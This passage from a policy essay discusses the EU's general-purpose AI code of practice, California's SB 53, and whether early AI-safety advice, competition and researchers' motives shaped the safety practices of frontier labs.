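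The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, under which developers of the most capable models should assess severe risks, protect their models' weights and report serious incidents. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to meet its duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

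The leading labs had frontier safety policies well before SB 53 or the code existed, so law cannot explain how these practices began. It may help explain why they continue. Under SB 53, a large developer in California can no longer quietly delete its policy, and must publish and justify any important change. But the company still decides what the policy contains, and Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment the month after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Neither SB 53 nor the code requires a lab to develop interpretability tools, study corrigibility or isolate its products.

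### Making researchers want safety

In a separate 2017 article, Baum distinguished "intrinsic" measures, which make researchers want safety, from "extrinsic" ones, which apply outside pressure such as rules and payments. He argued that intrinsic measures matter partly because a rule's success can depend on researchers' attitudes.

SB 53 supports this point. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass it, along with transparency laws in New York and Illinois. A lab whose leaders already believed in such rules was a useful ally for legislators. The 1,171 signatures also suggest that Baum's kind of persuasion worked on many people who build AI.

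Yet these same people now say that wanting safety isn't enough. Amodei wants binding rules modelled on aviation, with technical testing for frontier models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the legislative principles Amodei proposed in November also include outside evaluators with employee-like access and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The 2018 Foresight workshop report had already expressed doubt that social pressure would be strong enough for AGI, because norms that work when little is at stake may fail when the stakes are high and there is no second chance.

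Baum was therefore right that motives matter, but in the race model, a team that sincerely prefers safety will still cut precautions if it minds losing enough and its rival is close behind. Better motives can reduce enmity, and a rule that binds every team can change the race. The labs' record since 2023 suggests that better motives hold up poorly under competition without such a rule.

### Whether labs would have done the same anyway

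Nobody can observe what labs would have done over the past decade without the early advice. Wang and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem when they checked companies against the White House commitments. They recommended that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify whether it had changed their behaviour, but the early advice came with no reporting.

Labs would probably have adopted some practices without the recommendations. Software companies tested their products for security flaws long before anyone wrote about AGI, and any company guards valuable trade secrets. Other researchers had trained agents on human preferences before 2017, though on simpler problems, so somebody else might have applied the method to language models. The recommendations on corrigibility more likely had an influence, because OpenAI's Model Spec uses MIRI's term and closely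 follows MIRI's definition.

The effect of a lab's ties to the advisers is hard to separate from other differences between labs. xAI and Meta, which had weaker ties, generally have weaker safety records than Anthropic and OpenAI, but they also have different owners, products and customers. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over how to build AI safely, so Anthropic attracted people who already agreed with much of the advice.

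The safety advice also conflicted. The 2017 Foresight workshop included arguments for delaying AGI and for building it sooner, before more powerful hardware could make its progress dangerously sudden. A lab that wanted to move quickly could therefore cite safety arguments for doing so.

The advisers may even have helped create the labs. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Without the advisers, the labs might not have existed, and nobody knows who would have built the first general AI systems instead.
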